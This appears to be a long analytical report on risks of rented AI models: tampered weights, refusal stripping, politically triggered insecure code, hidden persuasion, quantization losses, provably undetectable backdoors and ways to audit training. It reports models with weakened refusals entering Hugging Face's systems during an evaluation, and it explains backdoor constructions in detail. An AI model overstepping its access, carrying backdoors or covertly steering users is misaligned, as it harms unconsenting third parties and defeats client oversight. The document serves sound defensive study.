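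Someone who can edit a model's weights can replace individual medical facts in it with false ones. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,025 false statements by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The false version usually persisted when they reworded the question, and the model's score on a general measure of language ability did not change. In Llama-3 8B, false statements written to match questions from the US medical licensing exam changed 36.0% of the model's answers. Han and colleagues mostly measured how likely a model was to complete a sentence with the false fact, which is quite different from testing it in a medical consultation.

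The effect of a false fact on advice is hard to predict. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on text that gave false capitals for several countries, and matched copies on text that gave the true ones. When asked directly, the altered models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick the capital from eight cities. With the altered models, the rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the matched copies.

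The opposite mismatch also occurred. After training on fewer false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, but 26 of the 63 decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one involved facts it got right in those tests. A client that checks its assistant's facts one at a time could therefore approve a model whose decisions have changed.

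Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The false posts made up less than 2% of the training text. After training, 15 of the model's 36 answers included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, so the false story clearly appeared in answers to questions about other things. The rate varied widely between training runs, from 2 answers in 12 to 8 in 12, so the exact figure is unreliable.

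There is less evidence for law. The largest measured losses are the drops of 40 points or more at unofficial resellers, and nobody has established their cause.

### Answers the agreed model would have refused

Refusals at Prime Intellect fell from 98 of 100 harmful requests to 1 when the refusal-stripped copy was in place. The number of dangerous answers this produces depends mainly on how often users ask for them. If N is the number of requests, h the share that are harmful, and r the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, then

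additional harmful answers = N × h × (r_original − r_copy)

Suppose 1,000,000 requests pass through the copy and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests. The original would have answered 20 of them and the copy answers 990, a difference of 970. The result rises and falls in proportion to the assumed share:

| Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests | Answered by the original | Answered by the copy | Additional answers |
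|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 9,900 | 9,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 990 | 970 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 99 | 97 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

The true share of harmful requests for any given product is unknown. Figures for narrow but legitimate topics give a rough sense of scale. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that 0.04% of conversations on their own chatbot platform, or 1 in 2,500, concerned abortion. They also cite an Anthropic analysis in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. An insurer's assistant probably receives fewer harmful requests than a general chatbot, and an open-weight endpoint that anyone can build on may receive more.

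The other assumptions matter less, though they can still change the estimate severalfold. The original model refused only 82.5% of the requests in HarmBench. Using that figure and assuming the copy refuses none lowers the estimate from 970 to 825. If the client has its own filter that stops 80% of harmful answers, 194 of the 970 get through.

An answer also does not necessarily cause harm. Some answers will be wrong or useless, and some will repeat what a search engine would have found. Because the edited weights were already public, the additional harm falls largely on people who would not have looked for an unrestricted model, such as a customer in distress who asks the insurer's assistant about self-harm because it is already open.

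### Insecure code

A company that uses an AI model to write software may pass the model's mistakes on to its own users. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, on 50 programming tasks. The testers varied a phrase in the system prompt that described who the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

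Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the prompt contained no such phrase, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%.

Each of these rates comes from 250 answers, so the difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points. Among 120 phrases, chance alone would probably produce one or two gaps this large. CrowdStrike also found more broadly that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or the religious movement Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, made the code significantly less secure. This finding is more convincing because it presumably combines many phrases. A language model judged the code, and it identified vulnerable programs correctly in 91% of a sample that a person also checked.

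In a follow-up test, the model wrote a complete website for a Uyghur community group, with a sign-up form and a page for administrators. The site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page and read the members' data. In 35% of the repetitions, it also stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club produced a site with milder flaws.

CrowdStrike lacks the information to establish the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training the model to follow official political positions may have also led it to associate these groups with negative behaviour in general. Whatever the cause, no provider had broken an agreement, because CrowdStrike ran the weights as DeepSeek had released them. A client that found the same pattern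 in a rented model therefore could not conclude that anyone had tampered with the model.

Harm of this kind would also fall on particular groups that ordinary tests rarely mention. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* warns that a backdoored clinical model could give certain groups of patients too little pain relief, triggered by wording typical of the group. It does not describe an actual case. Collections of AI incidents can blur the distinction between possible and actual harm. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists earlier CrowdStrike tests as an incident involving indirect harm, although the entry describes an experiment.

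### Slanted advice

An assistant can give accurate answers and still steer its users. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models:

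| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Promoted books correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

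The last column counts people who noticed no bias as zero. Only 14.6% of those who used the chatbot that had a hidden intent reported any bias. The choice among the five models made no significant difference, so a client could not protect its users by choosing a different one of them.

Someone who could edit the insurer's system prompt could make the chatbot covertly promote one repair company. If the hidden persuasion moved customers as much as it moved readers, by about 14 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot, about 1,400 more of every 10,000 people who asked for a repair company would choose the favoured one. The effect might be smaller for customers, because people probably think harder about who repairs their car. The readers had little at stake, and most of them, given the option, took one dollar instead of the book they had chosen.

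Velez and colleagues found a far smaller effect on political views. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot, let them get used to it for four weeks, and then ran the experiment for eight more. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Among people who had used an unmodified chatbot, a single open conversation on the subject at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the first group, which was not distinguishable from zero, and by 21 points in the second.

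Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested questions to create openings. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people whom the hidden instruction led to at least one persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion was also weaker because it was brief. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

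The two experiments' results may differ because their users wanted different things. The readers had to choose a book and asked the chatbot for help, while most of Velez and colleagues' participants were asking about something else. Hidden slant is therefore most dangerous in products that people consult to make a decision. Advice about purchases, treatments and insurance claims fits that description better than conversation about politics does.

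Users of the slanted chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent. It would work on a provider with a reputation to lose, but an intruder would hardly care if the insurer lost customers. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them warier than ordinary users.

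### Actions taken by agents

An AI agent runs commands itself, so it can do damage before a person has read its output. In demonstrations, altered templates, vocabulary files and routers have all redirected these commands, but nobody seems to have measured the damage on users' machines.

The more commands an agent runs, the more likely it is to run an altered one. If a router alters one command in 1,000, a user who asks for a single command has a 0.1% chance of receiving an altered one. An agent that runs 200 commands has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of running at least one.

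The July break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of what agents can do when their refusals are weakened. OpenAI later traced the break-in to its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had entered Hugging Face's real systems during an internal evaluation with reduced refusals for hacking-related requests. OpenAI had weakened the refusals deliberately and knew which models it was running, so this was not a deviation by a provider. The models were also far more capable than an insurance claims assistant needs to be. But they harmed a company that had not asked them to do anything, and a client whose agent did the same might be held responsible.

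Agents also depend on the documents and tools they consult. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes an experiment in which clinical models were given medical guidelines that the researchers had tampered with. In 5,332 trials the changes affected safety, for example by omitting a warning, ignoring an allergy or giving a wrong dose. The models selected the harmful version in 2,984 of these trials (56%). The models themselves were intact, so proof that the provider was serving the right weights would not have prevented these choices. In a deployed product, a doctor might catch the error before a patient received the drug.

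### Quality losses that fall on some users

Undisclosed quantization may make a product much worse for a few of a client's users while leaving most unaffected. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five models on translation between English and 55 languages. When they stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in 4 bits each by one common method, its score fell by 0.3 points for translation from French, 1.5 from Japanese, 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam. Models with 32 or 70 billion weights rarely lost more than one point, though the 70-billion-weight model lost 6.2 on Zulu with the same method. The scoring system is not calibrated across languages, so a loss of 9.7 points in one language is not necessarily 32 times as bad as a loss of 0.3 in another.

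Exam questions are easier to compare. In *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, Soualhi (2026) gave four small models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, before and after reducing their weights from 16 bits to 4. These are the losses in percentage points for four of the languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.9 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
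| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 5.4 | 8.5 | 16.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | −0.2 | 3.6 | −1.6 | 2.7 |

The language with the largest loss differed between models, so a client cannot know in advance which of its users will lose most. The loss also varied by subject, averaging about 7.5 points in chemistry and physics but 3.7 in law across models and languages.

With 3-bit weights the gap may be wider. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found that small models' ability to predict text deteriorated two to four times as much in other languages as in English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no disproportionate loss in other languages for one family of methods. The findings are compatible, because a method from that family also caused the smallest losses in Marie and Fujita's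 tests. A contract that specifies only the number of bits therefore omits the quantization method, which also matters to users.

An overall accuracy test can easily miss such a loss. Suppose 5% of the insurer's customers write in Arabic, the assistant starts at 90% accuracy in both languages, and quantization lowers accuracy by 11.4 points in Arabic but not at all in English. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.57 points. The insurer would need about 23,000 questions in each round of testing to detect a drop that small at two standard errors. If it tested Arabic separately, about 80 questions per round would be enough.

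All these researchers quantized the models themselves. Commercial providers often serve larger models, which usually lose less accuracy when quantized, and audits of their endpoints have rarely compared accuracy across languages. The size of the loss for real customers is therefore unknown.

### Tracing harm to a change

A user who receives a bad answer has almost no way to trace it to a change at a provider. The screen shows the insurer's brand, and a router may have sent the question to any of several companies. The consequences can also appear much later, such as when a criminal finds a flaw in a website months after a model wrote the code. Even specialists may misidentify the cause. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that hospitals can mistake the effects of a corrupted model for a prompt-based attack, since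 there may be "no obvious trace of upstream tampering".

Honest models make mistakes too, so proof of a change is not proof that it caused a particular answer. If a change raises the rate of some outcome from p₀ to p₁, and never prevents that outcome, the share of cases due to the change is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁. Applied to the experiments, this gives very different results:

| Outcome | Without the change | With the change | Share of cases due to the change |
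|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o recommends the dangerous pair of drugs | 0.5% | 60.2% | 99% |
| Model answers a harmful request | 2% | 99% | 98% |
| Reader picks a sponsored book (hidden persuasion) | 26.8% | 40.7% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable code (Tibet phrase) | 19% | 27.2% | 30% |

A patient who received the drug recommendation from the altered model could be nearly certain that the alteration caused it, but a company with a flawed program could not be, because about 70% of such flaws would have occurred anyway. A client with thousands of records could show that the rate of flaws had risen, but could not identify which of its users the change had harmed.

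Both would first have to establish that the altered model had produced the answer. Prime Intellect keeps no request logs, so only its clients' own records could link a user to an answer. A useful record contains the time, the endpoint, the full text of the question and answer, and some way to reach the user. Keeping such records reduces the privacy that deletion is meant to protect. The public notice came nine days after the substitution ended, so a client that deleted conversations after a week and first learned of the substitution from the notice would have had none of the affected conversations left to review.

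A client that kept its records can send the stored questions to a genuine copy of the model and see which ones it refuses. This should work well for detecting missing refusals, because the genuine model refuses nearly all openly harmful requests. It works much less well for detecting slanted recommendations or slightly worse answers, because two runs of the same genuine model can differ by as much.

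## Mathematical limits on finding a backdoor

A client that suspects a hidden trigger, but has no idea what it looks like, could simply ask the model a very large number of questions. If a share p of possible test inputs contain the trigger and the client picks n of them independently, the probability that all n miss it is

(1 − p)^n

If one input in a million contains the trigger, a tester who asks 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it, and needs about 3 million questions for a 95% chance. A trigger can be much rarer. For example, a condition on 40 independent yes-or-no features of the input holds by chance about once in a trillion inputs.

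This calculation assumes that the client tests at random. A client might instead study how the answers change as it varies its questions, or read the weights if it has them. Mathematicians have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any such method in a reasonable time, if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

### A trigger that only one party can produce

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a provider to train a model for approving or rejecting loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications it kept back. But the provider can secretly turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few unimportant details in the application, and sells this service to applicants.

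The backdoor relies on a *digital signature*, the technique that lets a phone confirm that a software update comes from its maker. The signer creates a secret key and a matching public key. The signer can use the secret key to compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. Nobody can feasibly sign a new message without the secret key, even after seeing many valid signatures.

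The provider adds a signature check to the model and divides each input into three parts. The main content is w, a single bit y encodes the answer the attacker wants, and σ consists of details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of amounts. If h is the honest model, +1 means "approve" and −1 means "reject", the altered model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

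To get a loan approved, the provider sets y to 0, signs the application and writes the signature into σ. All other applicants get the honestly trained model's answer.

Suppose a tester had an efficient method of finding an input on which the two models differ. That input would have to contain a valid signature, so the method would forge signatures without the secret key. If forging them is infeasible, no such method exists. The same argument rules out every efficient black-box test for the backdoor, including tests that nobody has invented yet. A tester who has the weights might notice that the model contains a signature check, which would be strong evidence of a backdoor, but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

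Each signature depends on the rest of the input, so every application needs a different one. A client that catches one triggered application can't use it to make another, whereas a secret phrase works for anyone who learns it.

The proof assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. "Infeasible" here means that, as the keys get longer, the chance of success for any program with a reasonable running time shrinks extremely fast. The theorem doesn't give the key length needed to resist a particular computer. The input also needs enough room for the signature, which takes 512 bits in a common type. An image or a long document has plenty of space, but the unimportant digits of a short loan form could hold far less than that.

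Further training does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add one layer to any network so that the network gives the same answers as before but no longer responds to training. The modified network is redundant enough that changing any single weight does not affect its output, so every gradient is zero. A client that tried to fine-tune it would soon notice that the loss never changed, so a careful attacker would more plausibly protect only the signature check and leave the rest of the model trainable.

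In the bank's case, the provider hands over the finished model. A provider that also serves the model has an easier task, because it can put the signature check in the serving software and leave the weights unchanged. The proof does not depend on where the check is, so the limit on black-box tests also applies to commercial endpoints of any size. The statistical tests that auditors use to detect model substitution also fail to detect the change, because the altered service gives exactly the same answers as the honest one to anyone without the key.

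### When the tester can read the weights

A *white-box* tester has a complete description of the model, including all its weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that hiding a backdoor from this tester is strictly harder, because the tester can also run every black-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be hidden from a white-box tester in two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights.

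One of them uses *random Fourier features*. The network multiplies the input x by many lists of random numbers, takes the cosine of each result, and adds up the cosines using trained output weights:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i × cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

The g_i and b_i are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the w_i. A dishonest provider chooses a secret list of numbers k and draws each g_i so that g_i · k is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. If the terms for an application were 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7, they now add up to about −0.7 and the decision flips.

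To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish these g_i from ordinary random numbers. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base many codes meant to resist quantum computers on the same problems. The other kind of network uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The proof for this kind relies on the difficulty of the *planted clique* problem, which is to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden among randomly connected ones.

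In the Fourier construction, the provider trains on the client's data as agreed and tampers only with the random number generator. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature backdoor, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the two to get the key, k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the provider's, so the backdoor, though well hidden, may give the provider no power that others lack.

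Bogdanov and colleagues fix this in a class of deeper networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m. The provider picks a secret pattern z of +1s and −1s and draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the network gives x and x + z nearly the same output. This is a different kind of backdoor from the one in the loan example, because it makes two different inputs look alike instead of flipping a decision. An attacker could use it to create false matches. If the lattice problems are hard, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. In a small test with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted pattern gave a value of Az of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got down to only 0.03.

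Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered weights from honestly trained ones if m is much smaller than n. The tester's advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. This guarantee also requires the later layers to meet a strict condition, that small changes in their input cause only small changes in their output and vice versa. In the researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, which is too large to guarantee much. They leave a precise estimate for later work.

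### Language models and larger networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to any trained network, if the provider obfuscates it before delivery. The method uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. The provider converts the network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and turns it back into a network.

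The backdoor is a check inside the circuit. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short code from the input into a long number that looks random, and the check compares this number with a stored one. If the stored number were truly random, almost certainly no code would produce it. The circuit would then behave exactly like one without the backdoor, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. The provider instead stores a number generated from its own secret code, which it can use to trigger the backdoor. Nobody can efficiently tell that number from a random one, so nobody can efficiently tell the altered model from one without the backdoor.

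In a language model, the attacker has to hide the code in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable method exists and illustrate it with a simple scheme in which a correctly spelt word means 0 and a misspelt one means 1. A 128-bit code would then need 128 words, about half of them misspelt, which would look very odd in a question to an insurer's assistant. The researchers note that a second model could correct the typos before the question reached the first, but they expect attackers to find ways around such fixes.

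The proof compares obfuscated models with and without a backdoor, so it does not apply if a client insists on ordinary weights. Few clients have reason to accept an obfuscated model, and the method is far too slow for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical".

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) explains that no efficient tester can trigger this backdoor, even with access to the weights, but that the construction isn't fully undetectable. A tester might therefore find out that somebody had added something to the model, but not what it does.

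Other recent work looks at backdoors in image classifiers that are already trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes how to hide a sparse secret pattern among a classifier's weights, and its proof relies on an assumption related to the one for ReLU networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also targets modern classifiers, but its evidence comes largely from experiments in which the backdoor survived several known defences.

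### What anyone has built

The proofs differ in what they let the tester examine, and the strongest ones have the least practical support:

| Construction | What the tester may examine | Main assumptions | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check in any model | Answers only | One-way functions | Image classification |
| Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Hard lattice problems | Small networks of this kind |
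| Fixed random first layer | Weights, with unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from matching it | Pictures of clothing |
| Obfuscated network or language model | Obfuscated weights | One-way functions and obfuscation; for language models, also a way to hide codes in text | Nothing so far |

Apparently nobody has built a backdoor into a model as large as the ones companies rent and proved that it is undetectable even to someone who can inspect the weights. A successful one would be hard to find, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. But an attacker has little reason to build one when most clients never see the weights. The attacker could instead add a signature check to the serving software, which requires only standard cryptography and would be just as invisible to those clients.

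### Backdoors learned from examples

The backdoors in the earlier experiments on altered fine-tuning data came from poisoned examples, and backdoors made this way cannot have the same protection as a signature. Kaneko (2026) gives a short proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If an attacker teaches a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, using only examples labelled as triggered or normal, then the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

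Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a harder rule, whose key the attacker drew at random from all possible keys, both stayed at chance.

An employee who can only add examples to a client's file therefore cannot plant a backdoor of the signature kind, and would have to alter the weights, the random numbers or the software. The result has limited practical value for the client, however, because to reconstruct the backdoor's rule the client needs many inputs that it already knows to be triggered, perhaps from an investigation after an incident. The proof does not help a client discover that a backdoor exists.

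### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender might do better by checking whether each input is a trigger as it arrives than by certifying the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyse this approach as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an honest model and is then given a random trigger. The attacker then builds an altered model that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the honest model on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with its trigger, and must tell which.

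With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with a probability of roughly

1 − C × d × ε

where C is a constant and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible this type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, taking few enough that they probably all miss the altered ones. It fits a fresh model to these labels and compares the two models' answers on the input in question. It then repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each fresh model uses about 200,000 inputs, and the defender errs at most about 1.5% of the time.

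A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing, but this method recognises it more reliably when it appears in an input, because the model's unaltered behaviour is easier to reconstruct from the other inputs. However, d grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee is useful only if the backdoor alters far fewer than one in a billion inputs. The general method would also take impossibly long to run on such a model.

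Some simple models allow a fast defence. A *decision tree* reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A change that affects few inputs must lie at the end of a long path, since only about one in a million random inputs follows a particular path of 20 questions. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes an unusually long path. More generally, Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove that none exists for logical circuits in general, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for all neural networks.

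The successful defences require the trigger to be chosen at random, but a real employee can choose any phrase. If attackers could choose the trigger along with both models, they could make the altered case look exactly like an honest one.

### Removing the effect without finding the backdoor

A client that can stop a backdoor from working may not need to know whether it exists. One defence that Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, the average barely changes. The client therefore needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, and too much noise ruins the model's ordinary answers. The method also assumes that similar inputs should get similar answers, which is reasonable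 when a loan amount changes slightly but not when someone inserts "not" into a sentence.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid showing the suspicious input to the model at all. Their method is easiest to see with a linear function, for which

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Suppose the correct function is f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the client wants the answer for (4, 1), which may be a trigger. It picks r at random, say (7, 5), and asks the model about (11, 6) and (7, 5). The answers are 45 and 31, and the difference is 14, which is correct. Each question looks random on its own, so if the model is wrong on one input in a million, the result is wrong at most about twice in a million times, even when (4, 1) is a trigger.

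This method needs no access to the weights and works whether or not there is a backdoor, but it requires the correct answers to follow a known mathematical pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it works when the answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one other well-structured type. They leave open whether more realistic data has patterns that would also work. Nobody knows of such a pattern for an assistant that answers questions about insurance claims in ordinary sentences.

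### Checking how the provider made the model

All the proofs about undetectable backdoors concern a tester who examines a finished model or its answers. They don't rule out checking how the model was trained. If a provider had to prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, it could not add a signature check to the weights afterwards, because the agreed program would not have produced the altered weights.

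The backdoor in random Fourier features would survive even this, since the provider runs the agreed program on the agreed data, so the random numbers need checking as well. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, that the provider could prove it drew them properly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Fine-tuning also uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the examples and set the starting values of LoRA's additional weights. None of these proofs shows that tampering with those random numbers could hide a backdoor in a language model, but the experiments on reordered training data are a good reason not to let the provider choose them.

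Proving that a computation was done correctly takes considerably more work than the computation itself. Such a proof also helps only a client that can specify the training program in full. A client that relies on the provider's expertise to choose the method has no agreed program to check the work against.

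## Trials of systems that let a client verify training and serving

Researchers have tried four ways to check whether a provider trained and served a model as agreed. A client can plant markers in its own data and look for them in the finished model, or recheck a random sample of the training steps. A provider can run the work on hardware that proves which software it is running, or attach a mathematical proof to its answers.

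### Markers in the client's own data

The least demanding method, vTune, proposed by Zhang, Pal and colleagues in 2024, needs no cooperation from the provider. The client adds some backdoor examples to the training file. These might pair an unusual phrase with a reply that no ordinary model would give. After training, the client sends the phrase to the endpoint. If the reply comes back far more often than chance would explain, the model has learned from the client's file.

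A client needs to ask only a few questions to check whether the model was trained. If an untrained model would give the marked reply at most once in 1,000 tries, the chance that it does so three or more times in ten is about 1 in 8 million. Adding 50 marked examples to the insurer's 10,000 would raise the bill by 0.5%.

However, the markers prove little else. Jin and colleagues point out that vTune catches only a provider that skips fine-tuning completely and returns the base model. In their example of under-training, one epoch over half the data, training would still include about 25 of the 50 markers. That might well be enough for the model to learn them, since GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German from 20 to 90 examples, depending on the learning rate. A weaker base model could learn the markers too, and a provider that searched the file for odd-looking examples could train on those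 alone. Su and colleagues make the same objection to all methods of this kind, because a model can keep its markers even if the provider skipped work or altered the calculation.

The test runs through the ordinary endpoint, so the client can repeat it every day after training. If the markers suddenly disappear, the provider may have gone back to the untuned model.

### Rechecking sampled training steps

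AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues' auditing system, collects evidence during training and checks it later. Before any client signs a contract, the provider publishes a *commitment* to the base model, a cryptographic fingerprint that ties the model to particular weights without revealing them. The client computes fingerprints of its own examples.

During training, the software divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few consecutive steps. The software stores the numbers that cross the edges of the blocks, including activations, gradients and weights, and sends their fingerprints to the client. It doesn't need to store the numbers inside a block, because anyone with the numbers that enter the block can recompute them.

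After training, the client picks some blocks at random. The provider loads them into a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. A program in the TEE compares the stored numbers with the fingerprints, repeats each block's calculation and checks that the results match. The client learns only whether each block passed, so the weights stay secret.

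The fingerprints are useful even though the suspected provider computed them, because each block's outputs must be the next block's inputs. The chain starts from the committed base model and the client's own examples, so if the provider makes up a result, at least one block will have inputs that do not lead to its outputs. Checking that block exposes the fabrication.

These are the costs for Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, per 2,048 training examples:

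| Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

Even the smallest model tested, an image classifier, took 31 times as long to train entirely inside the TEE, and the language models did not fit into its 16 GB of memory.

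Storage grows with the number of steps. The insurer's job puts 30,000 examples through the model (10,000 for three epochs). If these examples were similar to those in the test, the provider would have to keep about 2.6 to 4.5 terabytes until the client finished checking.

The percentages in the table also come from training with a simple optimizer. With AdamW, which is more common for language models, the extra training time for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 21% to 33% and the storage from 146 GB to 207 GB. Qwen3-14B needed too much memory to train with AdamW on the team's machines. With LoRA, the overhead was 13–17% for both models.

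### How many blocks to check

Suppose a run has N blocks, the provider altered k of them and the client checks n at random. The probability that the client misses every altered block is

P(miss) = (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are altered and the client checks 10 at random, the chance that it misses every altered block is 900/1,000 × 899/999 and so on for ten factors, or about 0.35, so the client detects the deviation about 65% of the time. If only one block is altered, checking 500 gives a 50% chance of detection. For a 95% chance, the client would have to check 29 blocks if 100 are altered, 258 if 10 are altered, and 950 if only one is.

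A small, targeted edit is therefore harder to catch than skipped training. Jin and colleagues used the formula to calculate detection rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps:

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips 50% of the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips 25% of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces all layers at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
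| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10%, all where examples enter | 97.8% |
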